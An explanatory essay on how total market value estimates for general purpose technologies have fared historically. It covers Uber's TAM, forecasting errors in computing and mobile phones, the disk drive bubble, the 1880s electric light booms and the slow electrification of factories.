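# Market value estimates for general purpose technologies: the past record and what it implies for AI

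## What a total market value estimate claims and how to score it

A total market value estimate is a figure for the whole market, or the whole economic value, that a new technology will open. In business it is usually a total addressable market, or TAM, which is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every possible customer in a defined market. Founders present a TAM to venture capital firms, and companies about to list their shares use one to explain the gap between their present revenue and the price they are asking, as Nolan describes in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (2026). The ride-hailing company Uber gave a TAM of about $6 trillion when it listed in 2019, and in August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was reportedly preparing to give one of more than $30 trillion.

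A TAM estimates the size of a market, not any company's sales or profit. Investors' realized returns also depend on how fast buyers adopt the technology, what they pay for it, how many rivals share the market and how much money it takes to reach it. Investors can therefore lose everything they put in even if they estimate the market's size correctly.

### Which technologies are general purpose

The largest estimates are for general purpose technologies. The idea comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992, journal version 1995), which gives these technologies three traits: they spread to most sectors of the economy, they keep improving, which lowers costs for their users, and they make further innovation easier in the sectors that adopt them. Each trait makes the market harder to size. Wide use leaves a market without a clear boundary,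 steady improvement makes today's price a poor guide to future prices, and some of the eventual demand will come from products that nobody has invented yet.

Much of the record of such estimates comes from computing, electricity, the internet and biotechnology, but economists disagree about whether all four are general purpose technologies. Electricity is the least disputed. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, rank it and information technology as probably the two most important examples so far. They reject the economist Robert Gordon's view that information technology did not match electricity. That disagreement is mostly about the size of the effect, but those who apply the term strictly count only two or three general purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution and consider information technology the doubtful one.

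Whether the internet counts as a separate general purpose technology or a late part of computing is largely a matter of convention. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, searched three million US patents for signs of a general purpose technology and found mostly information technologies, especially those behind internet transactions and object-oriented software.

Biotechnology has the weakest claim to being a general purpose technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists electricity, semiconductors and the internet among its examples but omits biotechnology. Feldman and Yoon's *An empirical test for general purpose technology* (2012) treats the founding patents on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, as a "credible" candidate. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey write in *General Purpose Technologies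 in Theory, Application and Controversy* that observers saw biotechnology's potential to become a general purpose technology early on, whereas computers and the internet became general purpose technologies by surprise. They also treat the status as a matter of degree that changes over time, and write that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 but clearly did by 1990.

### Four ways of reaching a figure

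The simplest method is to add up what buyers already spend in the category. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, did this for Uber in June 2014, just after investors had bought shares at a $17 billion valuation. In *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches*, Damodaran (2014) defined the market as the world's taxis and limousines. He counted $20 to $25 billion a year in Tokyo, $14 billion in Britain and $11 billion in the United States, then added $50 billion for everywhere else on his own judgment, for a total of $100 billion. Uber (2019) used the same method for its newer businesses in its share prospectus. It counted the $2.8 trillion spent worldwide in restaurants, cafés and bars as the market for meal delivery, and the $3.8 trillion that businesses spend on trucking as the market for freight.

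Present spending can be measured, but using it to estimate a market's total value assumes the market won't grow. Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber with a seat on its board, objected to this assumption in *How to Miss by a Mile* (Above the Crowd, 2014). He argued that a cheaper and more reliable ride draws in people who never took taxis. Uber's chief executive had put San Francisco's old taxi and limousine trade at about $120 million a year, and said in June 2014 that Uber alone was already taking in a sizable multiple of that in the city.

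Gurley based his own figure partly on the cost of what a new product might replace, in this case the private car. One billion cars at $6,000 a year each in ownership costs came to $6 trillion a year. He assumed that services like Uber would take between 2.5 and 12.5 percent of that, added a taxi market three to six times its old size, and arrived at a range of $450 billion to $1.3 trillion.

Five years later Uber arrived at almost the same $6 trillion and did not reduce it. The company multiplied about 850 million cars in 175 countries by an average of 8,800 miles a year, which gave 7.5 trillion miles, and added 4.4 trillion miles of travel on public transport. To convert car miles to dollars, it took the American Automobile Association's estimate that owning and running a car costs 75 cents a mile in the United States and adjusted it for purchasing power in other countries, which gave a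 world average of 64 cents. It valued public transport at 23 cents a mile, and car trips of under three miles at a blend of the two rates. The total was $5.7 trillion, which Stratechery's *Uber Questions* put at about 7 percent of gross world product. Uber also gave a narrower "serviceable" market of $2.5 trillion, which covered only car trips of under 30 miles in the 57 countries where it operated without severe legal restrictions.

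This calculation measures what it now costs to move people around, not what they would pay Uber. Of the 75 cents a mile for the United States, 29 are depreciation, 12 insurance and 11 fuel, and none goes to a driver, because owners drive themselves. In 2018 Uber's riders traveled about 26 billion miles and the company booked $41.5 billion for the rides, or roughly $1.60 a mile. That is two and a half times the average rate at which Uber had valued the car miles it hoped to win. To win most of them, it would have had to cut its price by more than half, and it was counting on self-driving cars and cheaper shared rides to do that. Damodaran, who read the prospectus in spring 2019, mocked the breadth of the estimate by saying he was surprised it left out the calories people burn by walking. The prospectus did call Uber's market data "inherently imprecise."

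Economists often start instead from the value a technology creates for its users. Suppose a commuter would pay up to $30 for a ride and gets it for $12. The $18 difference is consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay. An estimate of value to users counts the full $30, while the seller has revenue of $12 and perhaps a dollar or two of profit. Such an estimate can be very large and correct but still of little use to an investor, because the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations.

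The remaining method is to forecast profits and convert them into present value, which is what future money is worth today after discounting for waiting and risk. At a discount rate of r, a sum due in t years is worth that sum divided by (1 + r)^t today. Of the four methods, only this one gives a result that an investor can compare directly with a price. It also needs the most assumptions, starting with the size of the market.

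### From market to return

Written out, the assumptions form a chain of multiplications:

Profit in a given year = old spending × share adopted × (new price ÷ old price) × change in volume × company's share × profit margin

Present value to investors = the sum of each year's profit ÷ (1 + r)^t, less the present value of the capital put in

Old spending is what buyers paid for the task before the new technology. The share adopted is the fraction of the task done with the new technology by the year in question. Change in volume is how much of the task people buy at the new price, as a multiple of what they bought at the old price.

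In an invented example, buyers spend $1 trillion a year on some task, and by year ten a new technology has taken over the work that accounted for 40 percent of that spending, or $400 billion. The new method costs a quarter as much and people buy the same volume, so the sellers' revenue is $100 billion. One company gets 20 percent of that revenue, or $20 billion, and its 15 percent margin gives it a profit of $3 billion in year ten. That profit is worth about $1.2 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the company earned nothing before year ten and $3 billion in every year from then on, the whole stream would be worth about $12.7 billion today before subtracting the capital invested, which is a little over 1 percent of the $1 trillion market estimate, even though that estimate was correct.

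The estimate multiplies the six links together, so modest optimism at each one compounds. Someone who overestimates every link by 30 percent will estimate a profit nearly five times the true figure.

Price and volume deserve the most suspicion, since a replacement-cost estimate like Uber's leaves both out. In the invented case, volume stayed flat, so cutting the price by three quarters also cut spending by three quarters. In practice, the effect on spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant e, cutting the price to a quarter of its old level multiplies volume by 4^e. If e is 0.5, volume doubles and spending halves, and if e is 1.5, volume rises eightfold and spending doubles. A lower price increases total spending only if e is above 1. Gurley and Damodaran's real disagreement was over this elasticity,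 which Gurley assured his readers was high for Uber, though he gave no number.

Damodaran's valuation of Uber applies the chain to a real company. He assumed that the taxi market would grow by 6 percent a year to $183 billion in 2024, and that Uber would win a tenth of it and keep 20 percent of the fares, for revenue of about $3.6 billion. At a 40 percent margin, that gave about $1.4 billion of operating profit. He also assumed that Uber would invest a dollar for every five dollars of added revenue and had a 10 percent chance of failing and being worth nothing. He discounted the cash flows at 12 percent, falling to 8 percent as the business matured. The result was $5.9 billion, about a third of what investors had just paid. He calculated that to justify their price, the market would have to be about three times as large or Uber's share at least twice as high.

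### Scoring an estimate

Damodaran put a year on his forecast, so anyone can check it. He expected Uber to take a tenth of a $183 billion market in 2024, or $18.3 billion in fares. Uber reported $22.8 billion of gross bookings from rides in the last quarter of that year, an annual rate about five times his forecast. Bookings alone don't show how much of the error came from the size of the market and how much from Uber's share of it. Gurley had argued for an opportunity 25 times Damodaran's $10 billion, or $250 billion. By the end of 2025, Uber's bookings from rides were running at about $110 billion a year, less than half of that, but Gurley gave no date, so his figure may still prove right. Uber's $5.7 trillion, which the company believed it could address "over the long-term", has no date either, and no result could prove it wrong.

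The investment research firm Morningstar did give a year for each of its estimates. Its *Uber May Pick Up Investors Along With Riders In Its IPO* (2018) gives an addressable market of $630 billion by 2022, and its *Uber's IPO Looks Attractive*, from the time of the share sale, gives $411 billion by 2023 for ride-sharing outside China. Over five years, published estimates of Uber's market varied by a factor of 57.

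| Source | Made in | What it counts | Yearly market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | 2014 | World spending on taxis and limousines | $100 billion |
| Above the Crowd | 2014 | Enlarged taxi market plus a slice of car-ownership costs | $450 billion to $1.3 trillion |
| Morningstar | 2018 | Uber's addressable market by 2022 | $630 billion |
| Morningstar | 2019 | Ride-sharing outside China by 2023 | $411 billion |
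| Uber | 2019 | All car and public transport miles in 175 countries | $5.7 trillion |

A fair score also compares the estimate with an outcome that measures the same quantity. According to Quartr's *Uber Technologies (UBER) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), Uber had gross bookings of $193.5 billion and revenue of $52.0 billion in 2025. The right figure to compare with the $5.7 trillion is what riders paid for rides. Gross bookings also include meals and freight, and revenue leaves out most of what goes to drivers and restaurants. The word "return" needs the same care, because writers use it for industry revenue, company profit, shareholders' gains and the benefit to society, which can differ enormously for the same technology.

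Growth over long periods also has to be adjusted for inflation. At 3 percent a year, prices rise by about 80 percent in twenty years, so a market that grew by 80 percent in dollars over that time has not grown in real terms. Shareholders' returns should also be compared with a benchmark, usually a broad share index held over the same years. An investor who doubled her money on a new technology in ten years while the index tripled ended up with a third less than if she had bought the index.

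The easiest rule to break is to count failures along with successes. If ten companies are each priced at $10 billion based on the same expected market, and nine become worthless while the tenth rises fivefold, the survivor looks like a success but investors as a group have lost half their money. Failed technologies also drop out of the record. Bekar and colleagues point out that hydrogen fuel cells had many of the characteristics of a general purpose technology but never became efficient enough to spread. A list of general purpose technologies is drawn up afterwards and includes only winners, so a forecaster who was bullish about everything would score well on it.

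An early technology may have no total market estimate to score. Nobody could add up the uses of the computer before people had thought of them. In such cases, we have to use market capitalization, the total price of a company's shares, instead. Nolan reports that the 199 internet stocks tracked by the Morgan Stanley analyst Mary Meeker had a combined market capitalization of $450 billion in October 1999, on $21 billion of sales and $6.2 billion of losses.

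Working backwards from such a price gives the sales needed to justify it. To earn 10 percent a year for ten years without dividends, the holders of those shares needed them to be worth about $1.17 trillion in 2009. If buyers in 2009 paid twenty times yearly profit, and margins were 15 percent, the companies needed sales of nearly $390 billion, more than eighteen times what they had. The multiple and the margin are assumptions, and other choices would change the answer a good deal. A share price is therefore an imprecise substitute for a market estimate, because it depends on beliefs about rivals, margins and risk as well as the size of the market. A fall in interest rates can also raise it even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

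## Forecasting the size of a market: the record in computing

Nobody published an estimate of the total market for computers in their first years, but a few people predicted how many machines would be needed. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought it quite possible that "one machine would suffice to solve all the problems" the whole country had for it, according to Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015). His laboratory was designing a computer, so he knew the technology as well as almost anyone. He seems to have been thinking of the scientific calculations that people then did by hand.

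A better-known remark, that there is a world market for about five computers, is usually attributed to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943. The IEEE Computer Society calls it "probably apocryphal." It probably comes from something his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told IBM's stockholders on April 28, 1953. Freakonomics gives IBM's explanation, taken from the *Yale Book of Quotations*, that the younger Watson was talking about a single model, the IBM 701. IBM had shown a paper plan of the machine to some 20 organizations, expecting five orders, and got 18. The forecast therefore covered one product and some 20 specific prospects, and it was too low by a factor of 3.6.

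IBM also misjudged what those customers would pay. It had begun the 701 as a "Defense Calculator" during the Korean War, and when production costs ran over plan, it doubled the monthly rent. History of Computer Communications recounts that customers paid the higher price, to the younger Watson's "total amazement." The number of IBM systems in use then rose from 29 in 1955 to 738 in 1959. Most of the customers were large companies automating their accounts and transactions, work that a physicist in 1946 would not have listed as a problem for a computer.

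### The mobile phone forecast

Around 1980 AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone system, received a now famous forecast of about 900,000 American mobile phone users by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* attributes the forecast to the consulting firm McKinsey, while the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia attribute it to AT&T's own Bell Labs. According to the trade publication RCR Wireless, the US reached one million subscribers less than four years after the commercial launch in October 1983, so it passed the forecast about thirteen years early.

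At the prices of the time, the forecast of 900,000 was reasonable. Fortune (1984) put the cost of a car phone with its transceiver and antenna at about $2,500 installed, or more than $7,000 in today's money. In Chicago, Ameritech charged $22 a month plus 22 to 38 cents a minute. Someone who talked for ten minutes a day at 30 cents a minute would have paid about $1,360 a year on top of the equipment. The newsletter So What? attributes the low figure to bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high cost. All of these drawbacks were real in 1980, but the forecast could be right only if they remained twenty years later.

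Forecasts over much shorter periods were low too. The Los Angeles system had about 15,000 subscribers within six months of its launch in 1984, nearly twice the initial estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). AT&T had little part in this early growth, and in 1994 it bought McCaw Cellular for about $11.5 billion to get into the business.

### The price of a calculation

Both misses came from counting existing uses at existing prices. For computers, we know unusually well how fast prices changed. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected the price and speed of 253 devices, starting with mechanical calculators, and calculated what a standard amount of computation cost on each. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one unit, so his results can be converted into hours of hand calculation. The table shows how many hours' worth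 of hand calculation one 2006 dollar bought on the median machine of each period.

| Period | Hours of hand calculation per dollar |
|---|---|
| By hand | 0.6 |
| Late 19th century | 2 |
| 1900–1939 | 3 |
| 1940–1949 | 11 |
| 1950–1959 | 360 |
| 1960–1969 | 8,200 |
| 1970–1979 | 470,000 |
| 1980–1989 | 5.9 million |
| 1990–1999 | 13 billion |
| 2000–2006 | 2 trillion |

(The cost Nordhaus prints for the 1950s is a hundred times too high to fit his own growth rates, and the table follows the growth rates.)

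The cost of a calculation fell by about 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, and by about 47 percent a year after 1980. It fell by a factor of seven trillion from hand calculation to the machines of 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the rapid decline continued and slowed only from the mid-2010s, even though productivity growth in many countries had been slower since the mid-2000s.

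A price that falls 31 percent a year drops to a fortieth of its original level in ten years, so a market forecast is extremely sensitive to the price elasticity of demand. A fortyfold price cut roughly halves total spending if the elasticity is 0.8 and roughly doubles it if the elasticity is 1.2. No forecaster in 1955 could have told these two elasticities apart, so even a perfect forecast of prices would have left the size of the 1965 market uncertain by a factor of more than four. Over twenty years the factor is about 19.

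The elasticity is hard to know in advance because it depends on uses that don't exist yet. Nordhaus has the same problem when he measures past prices. His index tracks the price of tasks that machines could already do at each date, which for the early machines was mainly addition. The standard tests of 2000 included particle physics simulations that nobody would have tried on a computer of 1966, let alone an adding machine. He argues that the index would show an even steeper fall in price if he could price today's mix of tasks at every earlier date. His figures also leave out the cost of software, which became a large part of what users pay for.

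The adding machine shows that falling prices can't explain all of the growth in demand. Fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the industry began in the 1870s. Manufacturers made 6,700 in the 1890s and 780,000 between 1911 and 1920. Over roughly the same period, the cost of a calculation fell by only about 1 percent a year. Nordhaus tried a variant of one of the early calculators and gave up after an hour without completing a single addition. The later machines had keyboards, and office clerks could work them. In a 1909 comparison published by Burroughs, one of the makers, a clerk with a machine added a column of figures in a sixth of the time it took by hand.

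### Disk drives, where the forecast was right

The hard disk drive industry of the early 1980s tested whether investors should forecast high and buy, as the evidence so far might suggest. Its product was the Winchester drive, which sealed the disk and its reading heads in one case and suited the new small computers. The market was tiny at first. In 1979 only three companies sold the 8-inch version, and IBM made an estimated 13,600 of the roughly 16,500 units.

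In 1979, analysts projected that sales to computer manufacturers would grow from $27 million in 1978 to $700 million in 1983, and a year later they raised the 1983 figure to $1.1 billion, according to Novel Investor's *Speculative Market Myopia*. Gompers and Lerner (2003) report in *Short-Term America Revisited?* that actual sales in 1983 were $1.3 billion. Sales had grown 48-fold in five years, and the second forecast was less than a fifth too low.

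Money was also easy to raise. After regulators let pension funds invest in venture capital, the number of venture funds rose from 47 in 1980 to 113 in 1983, according to Fortune (2016). The funds invested in whichever kind of company was doing well. Between 1977 and 1984, venture capitalists backed 43 makers of Winchester drives. (Gompers and Lerner count 19 backed in the early 1980s, two-thirds of them in 1982 and 1983.) At the peak, more than 70 companies were competing.

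In mid-1983 twelve of the venture-backed companies were publicly traded, with a combined market value of $5.4 billion. By the end of 1984 that value had fallen 72 percent, to $1.5 billion. *Capital market myopia* (Sahlman and Stevenson 1985) argued that investors could have foreseen the fall from information they already had. Using the sales forecasts of the time and generous assumptions, it valued the entire industry at about $5 billion. In mid-1983 the twelve public companies, out of more than 70, were together selling for more than that. Their combined earnings were about $100 million, a quarter of it interest income, so buyers were paying 54 times earnings.

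For shareholders to earn 15 percent a year for five years without dividends, the twelve companies had to be worth about $10.9 billion in 1988. Assuming a valuation of 15 times earnings and a 10 percent profit margin, that required $7.2 billion of annual sales, more than five times what the whole industry sold in 1983. Industry revenue eventually reached about $30 billion in 1996, but most of the companies that investors had paid for in 1983 were no longer around.

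Sahlman and Stevenson used the word "myopia" for decisions that each make sense in isolation but are ruinous when many investors make them together. Gompers and Lerner add that the market seemed to price such companies "as if they were the sole firm active in a sector." Harvard Magazine's *Beyond the Bubble* (2001) describes the same pattern in workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, where dozens of companies each claimed a tenth of the business. Thirty such claims would add up to three times the market. Finance writers now call this error the big market delusion.

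Competition also reduced the profit on each sale. Every new entrant needed a feature the others lacked, and rivals then had to match it, which raised research spending and the cost of making a drive. The buyers were computer manufacturers, many of them young companies that might switch supplier or fail. A drive maker could do well only if its components, its design and its customers' products all succeeded.

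The disk drive industry's later history was very good for users and mediocre for shareholders. There were more than 90 drive makers in 1985 and fewer than 20 by the end of the century, according to the Computer History Museum's *1996*. The quantity of storage shipped grew by 73 percent a year from 1996 to 2010, a total increase of more than 2,000-fold. Yet industry revenue was about $30 billion in both 1996 and 2014, which means it fell by about a third after inflation. Silver's *Many Disk Makers Have Lost Their Drive* reported that near the end of the 1990s, overcapacity and price wars kept drive makers among the cheapest technology stocks relative to their sales, even though personal computers were selling extremely well.

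Bygrave, Lange and colleagues (2000), in *Capital Market Excesses And Competitive Strength*, view the episode more favorably. Only a handful of the start-ups survived, but they and IBM came to dominate the world market. Sahlman and Stevenson were wrong to worry that the bubble would damage American competitiveness, although the industry's later success did little for investors who bought the twelve stocks in June 1983.

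### Where the lasting profits were

Disk drives were essential to every personal computer, so supplying an essential part was not enough to make a company rich. In the mainframe era the profits went mostly to IBM, which sold or rented the whole system, including hardware, software and service. IBM traces its reputation in mainframes to the 700 series, which began with the 701. Customers who had written their programs for IBM machines found it expensive to switch to another supplier.

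With the personal computer, different companies made different parts of the system. When IBM released its own in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both suppliers were free to sell to its competitors. Other manufacturers could then build nearly identical machines, but they still had to buy those two parts. In the 1999 financial year, net profit was about 39% of sales at Microsoft and about 25% at Intel. At Dell, one of the most successful computer manufacturers, it was about 7% in the year to January 2000. IBM lost $8.1 billion in 1993 and later sold its personal computer business.

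Someone who had correctly forecast the whole computer market in 1960 could not have bought shares in either of the two big winners, Intel and Microsoft, which were founded in 1968 and 1975.

### How often technology forecasts come true

These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they are a bad sample for judging forecasters in general. A few researchers have collected large numbers of forecasts and checked their accuracy.

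Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviews 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely by 2000. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communications were right. Albright's hypothesis is that the trends toward more capability and lower cost were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend them. Forecasters could thus foresee fairly well what the machines would be able to do, but the mobile phone forecast was still wildly wrong about how many the public would buy.

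Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) applied the strictest test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A prediction made in 2000 for 2010 passes if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts of up to ten years passed, against 14 percent of longer ones, even though longer forecasts had a wider margin. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecast's length and its method made a statistically significant difference. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting its timing.

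Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. This is some evidence against the common belief that technologists are always too optimistic about dates, but it covers only dates, not sales. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related review that Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, prepared for the US Defense Department in 2012. The review also favors quantitative trend methods for timing, and it warns against vague forecasts with no date or measurable event.

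Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much greater accuracy. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade those in their own fields from 0 to 1, with four to ten graders per forecast. The average grade was 0.76. As Albright also found, forecasts about information, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, did better (0.87 on average) than forecasts about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles (0.65).

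Most of the gap between 0.76 and 14 percent probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit, and they accepted a technology that had arrived in any developed country at any time before the deadline. They threw out forecasts too vague to grade and settled disagreements among the graders by judgment. Most importantly, they asked only whether the technology existed, so a tested prototype counted even if no army had bought one. They chose this standard because adoption depends on "market and competitive conditions" as well as on the technology. Those conditions are the main difficulty in estimating a market, so a score of 0.76 for existence gives little reason to trust a forecast of sales. They also note that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone having predicted them.

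Kott and Perconti mention one set of results that does concern adoption, from TechCast, a long-running project that predicts the year in which a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries. In TechCast's own validation studies, forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by between one year in one direction and three in the other. None of these studies evaluates a forecast made in dollars.

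### Trillion-dollar forecasts that disappointed

Forecasters underestimated the markets for computers and mobile phones but overestimated those for some other technologies, and a fair record needs to include both. In 2001 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation published a forecast that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter, would have a world market of $1 trillion a year by 2015. They counted the full value of products that would depend on it, such as computer chips and drugs.

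Whether the forecast was right depends almost entirely on what is counted. Lux Research estimated the market at $1.6 trillion for 2014 by including the whole price of any product with a nanotechnology component. This method can count the full price of a $30,000 car that contains a few dollars' worth of coating. BCC Research counted only the market for nanotechnology itself, which it estimated at about $26 billion for the same year. The forecast came true early by Lux's measure but was nearly forty times too high by BCC's. Companies that sell nanomaterials earn their revenue from the narrower market.

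The metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people would enter for work, shopping and play, has done worse. In June 2022, eight months after Facebook renamed itself Meta to show its commitment to the idea, McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion of value a year by 2030. Citigroup had already put the market at $8 trillion to $13 trillion for the same year. Neither estimate has failed yet, since four years remain. But from 2022 to 2024 Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, the largest investment in the idea, lost more than $47 billion on sales of about $6 billion.

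## How long adoption takes: the record in electricity

Investors who bought electricity shares in the early 1880s had picked a technology that would change the whole economy, but its adoption was slow. Twenty years later, American factories still got less than 5 percent of their power from electric motors, and the largest gains in output came only in the 1920s. The disk drive investors of 1983 waited only a few years for the sales they had counted on.

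### The price of electric light

In October 1878 Thomas Edison announced that he had "subdivided" the electric light, meaning he could run many small lamps from one generator. Existing electric lamps, which made an arc between two carbon rods, were too harsh and noisy for a living room. Gas companies supplied indoor lighting, and homes made up 90 percent of the lighting market, according to IEEE-USA InSight, an American engineers' magazine. London's *Times* printed Edison's announcement on October 8, along with a report that his light would cost about 5 percent as much as gas. By the end of the week *The Spectator* was writing of "a panic in gas shares." On October 16 financiers incorporated the Edison Electric Light Company, although Edison did not yet have a practical lamp.

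On December 28, 1879, Edison's assistant Francis Upton wrote to his father, Elijah Wood Upton, that a share in Edison's electric light company with a face value of $100 had just sold for $3,500. Someone had also paid Francis $50 for the right to buy five of his shares within a week at $5,000 each. Klein, writing for the History Channel's website, gives a price of $4,500 around New Year. The company had issued about 3,000 shares, so even the lower price of $3,500 implied a market value of about $10.5 million for a business that had not yet sold any light.

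Gas shares fell again, but The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* judged their holders "wiser" than in 1878 and put the loss at 5 to 10 percent. It also noted that the *Times* correspondent who visited Edison's laboratory now reported that the light cost one-fortieth as much as gas, but no such saving appeared. Edison's first large power station opened in New York in September 1882 and lost money until 1885. Kennedy and Delargy's *Shorting the Future* (2011) points out that the early utilities succeeded in rich neighborhoods, where customers cared more about the quality of the light than its price.

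### The British boom of 1882

In London, 39 electric light ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the public in 1882, according to Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, whereas Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886. Nearly half of the £2.2 million went to the Anglo-American Brush company and its affiliates. Brush owned the rights outside North America to a successful American arc lamp, and it took in about £500,000 in 1882 by selling regional rights to other new companies. Some of these companies planned to make money by reselling rights to parts of their regions. The company that bought the London rights raised £297,000 and spent £235,000 of it on them, leaving £62,000 for equipment, operations and marketing.

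On May 16, 1882, the stock market valued Brush at £1.72 million, seven times what its shareholders had paid in. Three days later, its market value had fallen by a third. *The Economist* granted that electric light might have a vast future but expected competition between rival systems to keep shareholders from getting rich. It noted that British railways had prospered without their shares ever returning to the prices of the 1840s railway mania.

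Brush shares recovered to a peak in early June and then lost 80 percent of their value by the end of December, partly because of the company's equipment. Its generators powered too few lamps to be cheap, and its indoor lamp was much worse than those of Edison and the English inventor Joseph Swan. The directors made things worse in August by paying a 100 percent dividend. In December they demanded more money from shareholders, who had so far paid only part of the price of their shares, to repay undisclosed bank loans.

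Kennedy and Delargy followed the companies of 1882 until 1914. The companies' shareholders got back 43.5 percent of the cash they had put in, including the value of any shares they still held. Of the 38 companies in this count, 28 went into liquidation, and 18 of those returned nothing. Someone who had put £100 into each of the 38, or £3,800 in total, would have received £714 over 32 years and ended with shares worth £24.

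British financiers later blamed the fall in electricity shares on the Electric Lighting Act of August 1882, which let a town buy out its electricity company after 21 years at the value of the equipment alone. The timing doesn't support this explanation, because Brush shares were rising in April, when the first draft of the law gave companies only seven years, and falling in August, when Parliament settled on 21. The Act also doesn't explain the size of the fall. British shares earned roughly 6 percent a year at the time, and at that rate £100 due in 21 years was worth about £29. Even if investors had expected a steady business to lose all its profit after year 21, its value would have dropped by less than a third.

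The crash also slowed the technology itself. For more than a decade, British electrical companies rarely raised as much as a fifth of the new money they had raised in 1882, and those that made equipment rarely raised as much as a tenth. American and German manufacturers used those years to build a lead they kept until after 1945.

The American industry had its own crash. Edison's companies had often accepted shares and bonds from new local lighting companies in part payment for equipment, especially in towns where gas was a strong competitor. This won customers but left the manufacturer with securities that were hard to sell in a crisis. In April 1892 Edison General Electric, which had absorbed most of Edison's companies, merged with its rival Thomson-Houston to form General Electric. The new company ran short of cash in the stock market panic that Insider Monkey, an investment website, dates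 to May 5, 1893, and its shares lost roughly two-thirds of their price that year. It stopped paying dividends in 1893 and did not resume until 1899.

### Why the factories waited

Most of these investors had bought companies that sold lighting, but from the mid-1880s the industry grew mainly by supplying power to factories and street railways. In a well-known 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David argued that electricity raised productivity only after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around it.

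*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to rebuild. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a steel shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only one machine was working. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and the holes that let belts pass between floors helped fires spread.

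A factory first used an electric motor in 1883. For about a decade afterward, most manufacturers that adopted motors replaced the steam engine with one or two large ones. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor went on as before.

Factories next divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, ran about 40 workshops this way in the early 1890s. Managers could shut down one group without stopping the others, and a factory typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, so few owners would replace a working steam engine to save 0.1 to 0.75 percent of total costs.

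The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes along the ceiling and put up lighter, single-story buildings. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker was an enthusiast, and his figures came from the companies most pleased with the results. Even so, a 20 percent gain in output is far larger than a 0.75 percent saving in costs.

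Unit drive cost more to install. Machines in a group rarely all work at full power at once, so one shared motor can be fairly small, whereas separate motors must each be large enough for their machine's heaviest load. Together, the separate motors needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one. The greater obstacle was that owners of old factories had already paid for the building, the engine and the shafts, and would keep using them as long as running them cost less than building and running a new plant. Many manufacturers therefore got the full benefit only when their old plants wore out or they needed to expand. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from an electric line shaft until 1962.

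The price of power mattered too. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, write that factory electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when regional utilities' inflation-adjusted rates fell substantially. Until then, most factories with electric motors had generated their own electricity.

The table combines Devine's figures for total factory power and productivity with counts of electric motors from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*. Both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

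| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Share of motor capacity using purchased electricity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | n/a | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, then rose by half in a decade. A factory with a better layout produces more with the same machines, and it does not need heavy shafts or the strong walls that support them.

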